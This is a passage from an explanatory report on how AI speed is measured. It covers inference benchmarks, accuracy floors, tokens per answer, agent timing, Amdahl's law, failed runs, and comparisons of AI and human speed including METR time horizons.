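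MLCommons has moved to curves too. Its newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, sends requests over a network to any service, whether a company's own machine or a commercial cloud service. Its charts use steps instead of smooth lines between the measured points, because a smooth line could suggest a speed that the system never reached, for instance because it ran out of memory between two measurements (MLCommons, 2026).

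The November 2026 round, v1.0, includes results for Vera Rubin, the successor to NVIDIA's GB300. Nexithon Technologies compares two of these results. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, a Vera Rubin system generated 48,929 tokens per second in total, or 32 per request, and nine in ten requests received their first token within 9.2 seconds. With five simultaneous requests, the same type of system generated 804 tokens per second in total, or 161 per request, and nine in ten requests received their first token within 0.2 seconds.

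### How much faster is Vera Rubin than GB300?

The reported gain from Vera Rubin varies widely across three benchmarks. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Vera Rubin was 95% faster in MLPerf Inference v6.1, or about twice as fast. NVIDIA (2026) reports a factor of more than ten in MLPerf Endpoints. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a factor of up to 30 on coding-agent work, based on NVIDIA's own measurements.

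Part of the difference comes from the unit. NVIDIA's factor of ten is for output per kilowatt, with each user receiving an average of at least 50 tokens per second. Both systems ran the open model Kimi K3, but one had 32 chips and the other 48. The same two runs give three different ratios:

| Tokens per second | Vera Rubin | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 | 19 |
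| Per chip | 1,294 | 46 | 28 |
| Per kilowatt | 410 | 37 | 11 |

The gap between two chips also depends on the required speed per user. Near its highest speed per user, a chip can serve very few users at once, so its total output is small and almost any newer chip looks many times better. This may be why SemiAnalysis found a difference of up to 55 times between NVIDIA's GB200 and the older H100 at 75 tokens per second per user. At a lower speed, the H100 could serve more users, and the gap would probably be smaller.

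Even "tokens per second per user" has more than one definition. The Vera Rubin run in the table served 1,024 requests at once, and NVIDIA gives its average speed per user as 50.4 tokens per second. Dividing the total output by the number of requests, the method used for Nexithon Technologies' figures, gives 40.4. The Vera Rubin results were also provisional when NVIDIA published them, because MLCommons had not finished reviewing them.

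### Accuracy floors

An entrant could win a pure speed contest by making the model worse. The easiest way is to lower the precision, the number of bits used for each number in the model's calculations. Lower precision makes the model smaller and faster but can change its answers. Salaria and colleagues explain that operators can separately lower the precision of the model's parameters, the intermediate values in each pass and the key-value cache, and that each change can reduce accuracy.

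An accuracy floor is the minimum score a system must reach for its speed to count. Some MLPerf tests have 99% and 99.9% versions, which require a system to reach that percentage of the reference model's score. If the reference model scores 80, the 99% floor is 79.2. Entrants may lower the model's numerical precision as long as it still meets the floor, but a much smaller or badly damaged model would fail.

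The floor allows some loss, and entrants have a reason to use all of it, since a score above the floor brings no benefit. Keeping 99% of the reference score can mean a much larger relative increase in errors when that score is high. A model that falls from 80% to 79.2% makes 4% more errors, while one that falls from 98% to 97.02% makes almost 50% more.

A floor also covers only the abilities its test measures. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)*, a blog post by jianyuh (2026), describes an InferenceX result in which a form of speculative decoding cut the cost of a million tokens from about $2.35 to $0.11, at 150 tokens per second per user, with no measurable loss on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that current models solve easily. An unchanged GSM8K score would be poor evidence that a model could still find a detail in a 100,000-token document.

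MLPerf Endpoints has broader checks. During the speed test, it compares the model's tool calls with reference values, which can reveal errors that occur only under load. A separate test measures whether the model can fix real software problems. AgentX cannot check answers this way because its text is artificial. The benchmark also fixes the length of every model's output, as SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains, so it cannot detect a change that makes a model ramble or stop too soon. SemiAnalysis therefore tests accuracy separately.

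A chipmaker's benchmark entry doesn't show what a customer gets from a commercial service, which may use different settings. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) compares open models run by commercial services with Artificial Analysis' own copies of the same models, on tool use, scientific questions and long documents. Of 103 services, 24 scored significantly lower. The combined score has a margin of error of about 4.3 points, so some of the other 79 may have smaller losses that the test could not detect. Possible causes include lower numerical precision, limits on answer length and software bugs.

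### A checklist for speed claims

A reader can judge most published speed claims by looking for six details:

1. **The model and its precision.** A speed for a 4-bit version says little about the 16-bit version. In MLPerf results, the division matters too, because open-division entrants can change the model.
2. **The lengths of the prompts and outputs.** A system tuned for short questions may do badly on coding agents with 142,000-token inputs. Some totals also include the prompt. SemiAnalysis lists TileRT at 160 tokens per second per chip, but one user receiving 340 tokens per second from eight chips accounts for only 42.5, so most of the rest must be input.
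3. **The number of simultaneous users.** If a claim gives only a total, dividing it by the number of requests gives a rough speed for each. The cloud company CoreWeave advertised 441,740 tokens per second in July 2026, with 16,384 requests at once. That is 27 tokens per second each.
4. **The percentile.** A 90th-percentile wait of five seconds means that one request in ten takes longer. If delays are independent, an agent that makes 50 requests in a row has a 99.5% chance of at least one such wait.
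5. **The hardware and software.** The claim should give the type and number of chips, the software version and the date. For a ratio such as "ten times faster", it should also state whether the comparison is per system, per chip, per kilowatt or per dollar.
6. **The quality check.** The claim should name the test, the minimum score and the version of the model that took it. A good score from a slower, more precise version is no evidence about the version that produced the speed figure.

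## Measuring the time to finish a task

A speed claim can pass all six of those checks and still not show which system will finish a piece of work first, because models need very different numbers of tokens for the same job. Suppose model A starts writing after half a second and writes 200 tokens per second, while model B starts after one second and writes 80. Model A needs 4,000 tokens to solve a problem, most of them reasoning, and model B needs 800:

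model A: 0.5 + 4,000 ÷ 200 = 20.5 seconds

model B: 1 + 800 ÷ 80 = 11 seconds

Model A writes two and a half times as fast as model B but takes almost twice as long to finish. To match model B's time, it would have to solve the problem in 2,100 tokens or write about 380 tokens per second.

### Tokens per answer

Token counts began to matter more when models started to reason before answering. The talk *Trends Across the AI Frontier* (Hill-Smith and Cameron, 2025) reports how many tokens three models needed for the same set of tests. GPT-4.1, which does not reason first, needed 7 million. The reasoning models o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher but needed 72 million and 130 million. The median wait for a complete response was 4.7 seconds for GPT-4.1 and more than 40 seconds for o4-mini.

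Reasoning models also differ greatly from each other. Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, set 200 problems in mathematics, programming and science and counted every token the models generated, including reasoning. These are some of the results, with the effort setting in brackets:

| Model | Correct answers | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 82.0% | 3,177 |
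| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 86.0% | 4,692 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 7,481 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 28,582 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (max) | 82.5% | 83,585 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 for almost the same score, so it would have to write 26 times as fast to finish in the same time. The team found that differences between tokenisers changed the count by at most 10%, so they explain little of the gap. But the gap is probably larger than most users would see, because the team deliberately chose problems on which models' token counts varied most.

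Other tests have found smaller but still large differences. In *GardenBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K2 had similar accuracy, but Claude used fewer than 1,000 tokens and Kimi more than 3,000. On the hardest thermodynamics questions in *ThermoQA* (2026), Claude Opus used about 53,000 tokens per question and Gemini fewer than 3,000, while their accuracy differed by about six percentage points.

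A larger model can therefore finish sooner than a smaller one that writes faster. The largest Qwen3.5 model that Du and colleagues tested used less than a quarter as many tokens as the smallest, and answered 67.5% of the problems correctly, compared with 21.5%. Artificial Analysis found something similar in June 2026, when it began publishing the average model time per task in its main set of tests. Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic's more expensive line, took 6.4 minutes per task, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 13.5 because it used more tokens. The fastest of the leading models, Grok 4.3, took 1.5 minutes. By November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* listed a lowest time of 0.6 minutes, for GPT-6 Luna at low effort, but the company had changed the tests by then.

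### Logging an agent's time

An agent calls its model many times during one task. The model requests a tool, such as a web search, the agent's software runs it, and the model reads the result before choosing the next step. Most of these steps must happen in order, so small delays add up. In an example from Hill-Smith and Cameron, 30 calls in a row take five minutes at ten seconds each and 30 seconds at one second each. Running tools at the same time helps only a little. According to *SPORK* (2026), a paper on making agents faster, only 15% to 25% of the tool calls in two common benchmarks could run at the same time as the call before them.

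To find out where the time went, a tester can record a time stamp whenever the run moves from one stage to another:

| Part of the run | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | The user submits the task | The agent sends its first request to the model |
| Model time | The agent sends a request to the model | The last token of the reply arrives |
| Tool time | The model has written its tool request | The result reaches the agent |
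| Waiting for a person | The agent asks a question or requests approval | The person replies |

If an agent runs three 10-second searches at once, the log contains 30 seconds of tool time although only 10 seconds have passed. The tester has to count overlapping time only once, or the times for the separate steps will add up to more than the task took.

The wait for the first token is worth logging separately from the rest of model time because it includes any time spent in a queue. *JS²* (2026) found that decoding was the main delay on a lightly loaded server and queueing on a busy one. Tool times vary even more. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the median tool call in SPORK took 1.19 seconds, but the 95th percentile was 70 seconds.

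Repeated attempts consist of model time and tool time, so they need a label in the log rather than a separate row. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied this label in *AgentCgroup* whenever an agent ran the same test command three or more times in a row. They timed 144 runs in which Claude Code fixed software problems, 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash. Repeated tests took 7% of the total time with Haiku and 21% with GLM.

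The same study shows how much the results depend on whether the timing includes start-up. The model accounted for 40% to 45% of the total time, tools for 13% to 24%, and start-up for 31% to 48%. Start-up took so long mainly because the software had to prepare a separate container (a sealed-off software environment) for each task, averaging 3.5 gigabytes. Someone whose agent is already running would not have that wait. Without start-up, the model accounted for 65% to 80% of the time in the same runs.

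Benchmarks usually don't count time spent waiting for people. In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' test of long office tasks, agents work without live contact with a user. In a real office, an agent that finishes its part in ten minutes may wait an hour for someone to approve the result.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process while the rest stays the same:

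speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is that part's share of the original time, and s is how many times faster it becomes. If the whole process originally takes one unit of time, the unchanged parts still take 1 − p and the faster part takes p/s.

Martin Alderson, who has spent much of his career making software fast, illustrates the law with rough numbers for one turn of a coding agent. At 50 tokens per second, the turn takes 65 seconds: 40 for the model, 15 for tools and ten for a person to review the result. At 250 tokens per second, the model needs only eight seconds, and the turn takes 33. In the formula, p is 40/65, or 0.615, and s is 5:

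speed-up = 1 / (0.385 + 0.123) = 1.97

A model five times faster cuts the turn to 33 seconds, making it only about twice as fast. Doubling the model's speed again would save four more seconds, while halving the tool time would save 7.5. Even an infinitely fast model would leave 25 seconds of tool use and review, so the turn would be at most 2.6 times as fast as it was originally.

With an infinitely fast model, the formula becomes 1 / (1 − p), which is the most that any increase in model speed could achieve. Measurements of p vary widely. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that models took 71% to 98% of the time across several benchmarks. In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis put tools at about 12% of the time, which leaves about 88% for the model. The last column of the table applies the formula to these and other results:

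| Type of work | Source | Model's share of the time | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software, with start-up | Zheng and colleagues | 40–45% | 1.7–1.8 |
| Web search | *JS²* | 60–72% | 2.5–3.5 |
| Several agent benchmarks | *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* | 71–98% | 3.4–50 |
| Long office tasks | Artificial Analysis | 88% | 8 |
| Short programming problems | *JS²* | 99.9% | about 770 |

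Much of the variation comes from the tools. A short program runs almost instantly, while a web search waits for other people's servers. At the other extreme, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) gave agents scientific tasks that could involve training a small specialist model. Running code took most of the time, so even an infinitely fast language model would have less than doubled the agents' speed.

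On the office tasks, Artificial Analysis estimated that Claude Fable 5 spent about 25.5 minutes per task writing about 139,000 tokens, at 91 tokens per second, and another 3.1 minutes using tools. Doubling its output speed would save almost 13 minutes per task, while doubling the speed of its tools would save about a minute and a half.

### Timing agents that use a computer

Some of the most detailed timings are of computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two of these agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 tasks from OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as spreadsheets and web browsers.

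S2 and GTA1 both work in a loop. The agent takes a screenshot, a large model plans the next action, a smaller "grounding" model finds the right place on the screen, and the software clicks or types. S2 then uses the large model again to review what happened. GTA1 generates several plans at each step and uses the large model to choose between them.

Planning took 53% of S2's time and 75% of GTA1's, while reviewing or choosing took another 34% and 23%. Screenshots, clicks and typing together took only 3% and 1%. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because each prompt contained the history of all the steps before it. S2 needed 50 steps and more than 40 minutes to create a user account with access to a single folder. GTA1 needed 54 steps and almost twice as long.

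Two graduate students then worked out the fewest actions a person would need for each of the 369 tasks. The averages ranged from 2.8 actions in an image editor to 13.2 in a spreadsheet program. Many actions, such as clicking on a cell and typing a formula, can share one screenshot. Grouping such actions into one step reduced the spreadsheet average to 4.5 steps.

Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary, but these figures don't directly compare step counts. The 2.7 is the best agent's success rate (41.4%) divided by its result on the team's efficiency score (15.6%). The 4.3 comes from the grouped actions. The efficiency score also falls when an agent uses many steps on tasks it fails. An agent that failed 60% of the tasks, using an average of 31 of its 50 permitted steps on them, would score 15.2% even if it completed the other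 40% without wasting a step. The same division would then give 2.6.

The logs of individual runs are better evidence of wasted time. When the team asked GTA1 to make Bing the default search engine, it failed after 100 steps, 72 of which it spent in loops. The longest loop lasted 27 minutes, with the planner repeatedly giving the right instruction and the grounding model clicking in the wrong place. Such loops accounted for 66% of the steps in failed tasks that ran for more than 50 steps.

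Agents have since become much faster. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, tested newer ones on 50 tasks chosen to represent OSWorld, using identical virtual machines. They started the clock when the agent received its instructions and stopped it when the agent finished or reached a limit, so setup and scoring did not count. The times below are averages over all tasks, including failures:

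| Agent's model and effort | Score | Time per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (low) | 87.6% | 86 s | 1,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 90.8% | 90 s | 1,579 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (low) | 91.6% | 127 s | 1,564 |
| Kimi K3 (max) | 89.6% | 444 s | 10,435 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (medium) | 57.6% | 268 s | 4,125 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (low) | 33.6% | 492 s | 1,598 |

Kimi's long time fits its high token count, but Gemini 3 Flash Preview was slower at low effort than at medium effort even though it used fewer tokens. At low effort, the agent called the model 56 times per task, compared with 33 at medium effort, because it kept repeating actions that did not work. The number of steps can therefore affect an agent's speed more than the number of tokens. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 45 to 49 tokens per second. At that speed, 1,579 tokens would take about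 34 seconds, but the model and the agent's software took 76 seconds. The remaining time was probably spent reading screenshots and running the software.

Harder tasks still take much longer. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra at high effort scored 75.0% and took about 15 minutes per task, while Kimi K3 at its maximum effort scored 28.5% and took 80 minutes.

One of the team's experiments shows a limit of Amdahl's law. Ordinary agent software waits two to three seconds after each action before it returns a screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that responds within milliseconds, which cut this delay from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds per task. By Amdahl's law, GPT-6 Astra's average time should have fallen from 89.5 to about 77 seconds, but it rose to 99. Screenshots now often arrived before the program had reacted. After opening a "Save As" window, for example, the agent received a screenshot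 without the window and, 5.8 seconds later, asked for another one. The law assumes that the other parts of the task stay the same, but here the average number of steps rose from 5.9 to 8.2.

A faster component is therefore weak evidence of a faster agent. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that many papers report savings in tokens, actions or the delay of one component, which makes their results hard to compare. Timing the whole task avoids this problem. Aggarwal and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra take a new screenshot after every action instead of letting it group several actions. Its average time to finish a task at the highest effort rose from 127 to 183 seconds, and its score did not change.

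### Failed and unfinished runs

Failures often take longer than successes because the agent keeps trying until it reaches a limit. Leaving them out can make an unreliable agent look fast. Suppose two agents have a limit of 30 minutes and always use all of it when they fail:

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 90% |
| Time for each success | 5 min | 12 min |
| Average time over all runs | 15 min | 13.8 min |
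| Correct within 10 minutes | 60% | 0% |
| Correct within 20 minutes | 60% | 90% |
| Expected time to a correct result, with retries | 25 min | 15.3 min |

Agent X looks more than twice as fast if the tester counts only successful runs, but it is slower on average over all runs. The average over all runs can also be misleading, because an agent could lower it by giving up quickly. In the tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort had the lowest average time, 74 seconds, but scored only 61.8%.

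Comparing agents only on tasks that both completed removes the effect of one agent solving only the easy tasks, but it may leave very few tasks to compare. When Aggarwal and colleagues compared the effort settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash this way on OSWorld 2.0, only five tasks were left.

Testers can avoid having to choose a completion time for failed runs by measuring how many runs produce a correct result by a deadline. Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents deadlines of five, ten and 20 minutes on four scientific tasks. For each task, they tested 432 combinations of model, instructions and deadline, and ran each combination five times. One task was to use images of 20 galaxies to estimate their redshift, which is how much the expansion of the universe has stretched their light. Agents submitted an answer in time in 76% of runs, but 54% of those answers failed to beat a trivial guess by a set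 margin. Only about 35% of all runs therefore produced a useful answer by the deadline. Counting every submission as a success would have more than doubled the reported success rate.

Which agent does better can also depend on the deadline. In the example, X is better with a 10-minute deadline and Y with a 20-minute one, so it is best to report success at several deadlines.

Expected time to a correct result suits work that someone will repeat until it succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the formula is:

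expected time = average time per attempt ÷ success rate

An agent with a 60% success rate needs an average of 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67, attempts to finish a task. At 15 minutes per attempt, that takes 25 minutes. The time per attempt should include checking the result, because nobody knows to retry until they notice the failure. If we treat the computer-use test scores as success rates, GPT-5.6 Luna's expected time is 119 seconds and GPT-6 Astra's is 99 seconds, so Luna no longer leads.

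The same method works for tokens. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) recommends dividing total correct answers by total tokens, including those spent on wrong answers. Averaging a separate ratio for each question would give too much weight to short, lucky answers. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), Kimi K2.6 used 1.6 times as many tokens per problem as GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. It used 21 times as many per solved problem (6.7 million compared with 0.32 million) because it solved far fewer problems.

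The formula's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of their 50 OSWorld tasks. It fully completed 42 tasks every time and two tasks four times, but never fully completed the other six. If attempts were independent and the overall success rate were the same 87%, the chance of failing any given task five times in a row would be about one in 29,000. More retries would probably have added hours to those six tasks without producing a correct result, so a tester should report the share of tasks an agent never completes alongside the expected time for the rest.

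Results vary more in other settings. Wiedmann and colleagues found that in 42% of configurations, only some runs finished by the deadline, and that comparing configurations reliably took about five runs of each. Running times also vary. When Zheng and colleagues gave an agent the same coding task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds.

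## Comparing the speed of AI with that of people

An agent that takes 259 seconds to finish a coding task is fast only if a person would need longer. The human speed ratio is the person's time divided by the AI system's time. Zheng and colleagues gave their agent the same task three times. If a programmer needed an hour for that task, the agent would have been nine times as fast as the programmer on its slowest run and 16 times as fast on its quickest.

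Few researchers have timed AI systems and people on the same work, so writers often estimate the ratio of their speeds from figures that are easier to find. Some compare the clock speed of a computer chip with the firing rate of brain cells. Others compare how many words models and people process per second. The resulting ratios range from about one hundredth to a billion.

### Chips and brain cells

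An AI chip runs at about a billion clock cycles per second, while the connections between brain cells typically fire 1 to 100 times per second. The ratio of these rates suggests that AI thinks at least ten million times as fast as a person.

Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, objects that nothing useful happens in a single cycle. The calculation uses Nvidia's A100 chip, which runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second:

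1. Fetching a number from the chip's closest memory cache takes about 30 cycles, and the next cache takes 200 to 350.
2. With these and other delays, even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or 6,000 cycles.
3. A multiplication big enough to use the chip efficiently takes at least 100 microseconds.
4. A typical language model has about 100 layers with at least two multiplications each, and each multiplication needs the result of the one before. A forward pass therefore takes at least 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds.

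At 50 tokens per second, each token takes about 28 million clock cycles. One reader replied that the same criticism applies to the brain, since a single firing of a neuron does no useful thinking either. The ten-million-fold ratio therefore compares a clock cycle with a neuron firing, both of which are much shorter than a thought.

The limit of 50 tokens per second applies only when the chips are used efficiently. With the 4.5-microsecond minimum from step 2, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens per second. The figure of 50 is now out of date, since some systems run far faster, such as TileRT at 340 tokens per second for a single user, but the argument against clock speeds still holds.

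An engineer who works on AI chips argued in reply to Erdil that specialised hardware could close much of the gap. The brain has separate wiring for every connection, so they can all work at once, at up to about 1,000 steps per second. A machine could copy this with one multiplier for each of a model's parameters. By the engineer's count, Nvidia's H100 chip has about 564,000 multipliers, so a model with 175 billion parameters would need 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. At the H100's clock speed, each layer would run one to two million times as fast as a layer of brain cells.

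Erdil answered that distance would slow such a machine. With 10¹⁵ multipliers, a single chip would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes about three microseconds to travel a kilometre, so the clock could tick at most 300,000 times per second. The engineer proposed linking thousands of small chips optically, each with its own fast clock, but signals between them would still delay every token. Even 300,000 steps per second would be 300 times the engineer's figure for the brain, so the objection removes most but not all of the million-fold advantage. The engineer also doubted that anyone would build the machine, because slower hardware that many users share earns more money.

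Erdil prefers to compare computing capacity, which gives the opposite verdict. A common estimate puts the brain at the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, about the same as one H100. Leading language models at the time needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations per token:

10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹² = 1,000 tokens per second

10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹¹ = 10,000 tokens per second

If the brain could run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, a model writing 100 tokens per second would be only a tenth to a hundredth as fast.

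The first half of Erdil's argument reveals a weakness in this estimate. The figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second measures throughput, because the brain reaches it by doing a vast number of operations at once. A forward pass needs about 200 sequential steps, so brain cells, which manage at most 1,000 steps per second, could complete only about five passes per second. By serial speed, the model generating 100 tokens per second would be 20 times as fast as the brain. Another reader pointed out that 10¹⁵ is an estimate of the computing needed to imitate the brain's cells. A more efficient program might produce the same thoughts with much less.

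### Words per second

Words are a more natural unit of thought than clock cycles, and people have measured human word rates for a long time. The table takes a model that writes 100 tokens, or about 75 words, per second and divides that by several human rates:

| What the person does | Words per second | Human speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Types quickly | 1 | 75 |
| Speaks, at 160 words per minute | 2.7 | 28 |
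| Reads, at 250 milliseconds per word | 4 | 19 |
| Thinks, at 380 words per minute | 6.3 | 12 |
| Thinks, at the rate implied by AI 2027 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Thinks, with every thought written out in full | 67 | 1.1 |

The typing rate is Erdil's rough figure. The reading rate is close to the six tokens per second that Agrawal and colleagues give. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, equates 500 words per second with 50 times human thinking speed, which gives the rate of ten words per second.

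The ratios in the table also depend on how tokens are converted to words. Erdil counts 50 tokens as about 20 words, while the usual rule of thumb gives 37.5. Using Erdil's conversion would lower every ratio by almost half.

The figure of 380 words per minute for thinking speed has a weak basis. A 2023 forecast of language models in 2030 took it from an experiment by Korba on inner speech, the silent talking people do in their heads. Curionic's *Inner speech can clock in at 4,000 words per minute* reproduces what appears to be the abstract of that experiment. Participants silently solved verbal problems and then reported the inner speech they had used, which left words out. They then expanded it into a full statement of how they had solved the problem.

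The rate of 380 words per minute is for the clipped version. The full version was equivalent to more than 4,000. The same experiment therefore supports a ratio of either 12 or about 1, depending on which words are counted. The forecast uses 380 because people also read and listen at between 300 and 400 words per minute. That similarity makes 380 a reasonable convention, but it isn't evidence of how fast people think.

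A language model that explains each step in complete sentences is closer to the full version, which favours the lower ratio. But people do not produce 4,000 words per minute in their heads. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, had 20 adults time themselves making up sentences silently and aloud. The participants produced full sentences in their heads only slightly faster than they spoke them. The 4,000 figure therefore shows how much meaning people can pack into a few fragments. Both experiments relied on participants' own reports or timings, and *The rate of expanded inner speech* calls for physical measurements to check them.

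Knowing exactly how fast people think would not be enough to tell whether a person or a model would finish first, because models use very different numbers of tokens per answer. If both models generated 100 tokens per second, GPT-5.4 would take 32 seconds to produce an average answer in the tests by Du and colleagues, and DeepSeek V4 Flash would take 14 minutes. A person who needed 20 minutes per problem would take 38 times as long as GPT-5.4 but only 1.4 times as long as DeepSeek V4 Flash.

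### Timing people and AI on the same work

Timing people and AI systems on the same task makes it possible to compare their speed without deciding what counts as a unit of thought. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks they complete. This is partly because agents type quickly and partly because they take fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. METR does not publish exact times because they vary greatly depending on the company running the model and the agent's software.

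AI's speed advantage over people is probably smaller when agents take more actions than a person would need. Abhyankar and colleagues timed computer-use agents that did this.

Two studies from 2025 compared the speed of AI and people on office work. On OpenAI's GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, leading models were roughly 100 times as fast as experts, who needed an average of seven hours per task. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, by Wang and colleagues, found that agents took 88.3% less time than human workers, making them about 8.5 times as fast, but produced worse work.

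OpenAI's ratio counts only the time the model runs, not the time people spend checking and correcting its work. Suppose a model does a seven-hour task in four minutes, an expert spends an hour checking each result, and the expert has to redo half of the tasks from scratch. The average time per task is then 0.07 + 1 + 0.5 × 7, or about 4.6 hours. Using the model therefore makes the work only about 1.5 times as fast, even though the model alone is about 100 times as fast as the expert.

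METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, compared the scores of people and AI agents given equal time on seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research. The human scores came from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts scored slightly higher than the best agents with eight hours, and twice as high with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts.

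Those agents are now two years old, so their scores are out of date, but the design shows why a single ratio can mislead. The agents reached a modest score sooner than the experts did, so their human speed ratio for that score is greater than 1. They did not reach the experts' highest scores, so no ratio can be calculated for those.

Ratios from completed tasks also suffer from a selection effect. One of Erdil's critics claimed that whenever AI has learned to do a task, it has done it far faster than people. Erdil replied that this is close to true by definition, because people usually say that AI "can" do something only once it does it well in a reasonable time. Chess programs on ordinary computers in 1997 could, according to Erdil, play at the level of the best humans if they had vastly more time per move, but few people would have said that those computers had mastered chess.

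Another participant doubted the example, arguing that human players also improve with more time and use it better than the programs of that period did. But that objection applies to a match in which both sides get extra time. Erdil's point was that a machine can equal a person's work but take longer, and such a machine would fail a test that stopped it at the human time limit.

### What METR's time horizon measures

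METR's best-known measure also has hours as its unit, and people often mistake it for a measure of speed. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time. A common way to write the curve behind it is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%. An agent with a horizon of four hours and a β of 1 has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task.

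The formula for a model's time horizon does not include the agent's running time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, recorded how long successful people took but only how often the agents succeeded. If a company doubled the speed at which it served a model, the model's horizon would stay the same unless some runs had been hitting a time limit.

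In January 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take a person, so it doesn't show how long the model could work alone. An agent five times as fast as a person would finish a task of that length in 58 minutes, and a slow agent might need ten hours and still have the same horizon.

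Mistaking a time horizon for the time an AI system takes produces a larger error as horizons grow. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), included longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the finding that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The week is the time a person needs, so the finding does not mean that GPT-6 Astra runs for a week or that models become twice as fast every 3.6 months.

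Dividing the horizon by the agent's running time does not give a reliable speed ratio either, because it ignores failed attempts. If an agent with a 40-hour horizon spends four hours on a 40-hour task, the ratio is 10, but the agent fails half of such tasks. If failed attempts also take four hours and retries are independent, a correct result takes eight hours on average, and the ratio falls to 5.

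METR's human timings would still be useful for calculating speed ratios if someone published the agents' times on the same tasks. They have some known biases:

- **Context.** The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they do not know the project beforehand. METR says its estimates are probably longer than an expert would need in their usual job, so a ratio based on them would flatter the AI.
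- **Failed attempts.** METR averages only the successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failures into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Leaving them out makes people look faster than they are.
- **Missing timings.** According to METR, most of the longer tasks in its earlier set had no human timing at all, only an estimate. For those tasks, any speed ratio would depend on someone's guess.

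The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. A rise in an AI system's time horizon from three to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

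### Choosing a ratio

Someone deciding whether to give a job to an AI system needs the ratio between AI and human time for finished tasks, measured on similar work and including time spent on failed attempts and checking. The time horizon helps them first judge whether the system is likely to manage the job at all.

Component comparisons are useful for questions about future hardware because they can show that a much faster machine is physically possible. They cannot be used to predict how long a current model will take to complete a tax return.

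Word rates are most useful when a person has to keep up with the text a model writes. Supervision depends on how fast people read, so the disputed estimates of how fast people think do not matter for it. At 100 tokens per second, a model writes 270,000 words in an hour, which would take a person reading four words per second almost 19 hours to read.

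## How time and quality trade against each other

A human speed ratio compares two finishing times, but both the person and the AI system could usually have finished sooner by doing worse work. A speed-quality curve shows the quality of a system's results at several time limits, so a tester can compare two systems at each limit.

### Measuring the curve

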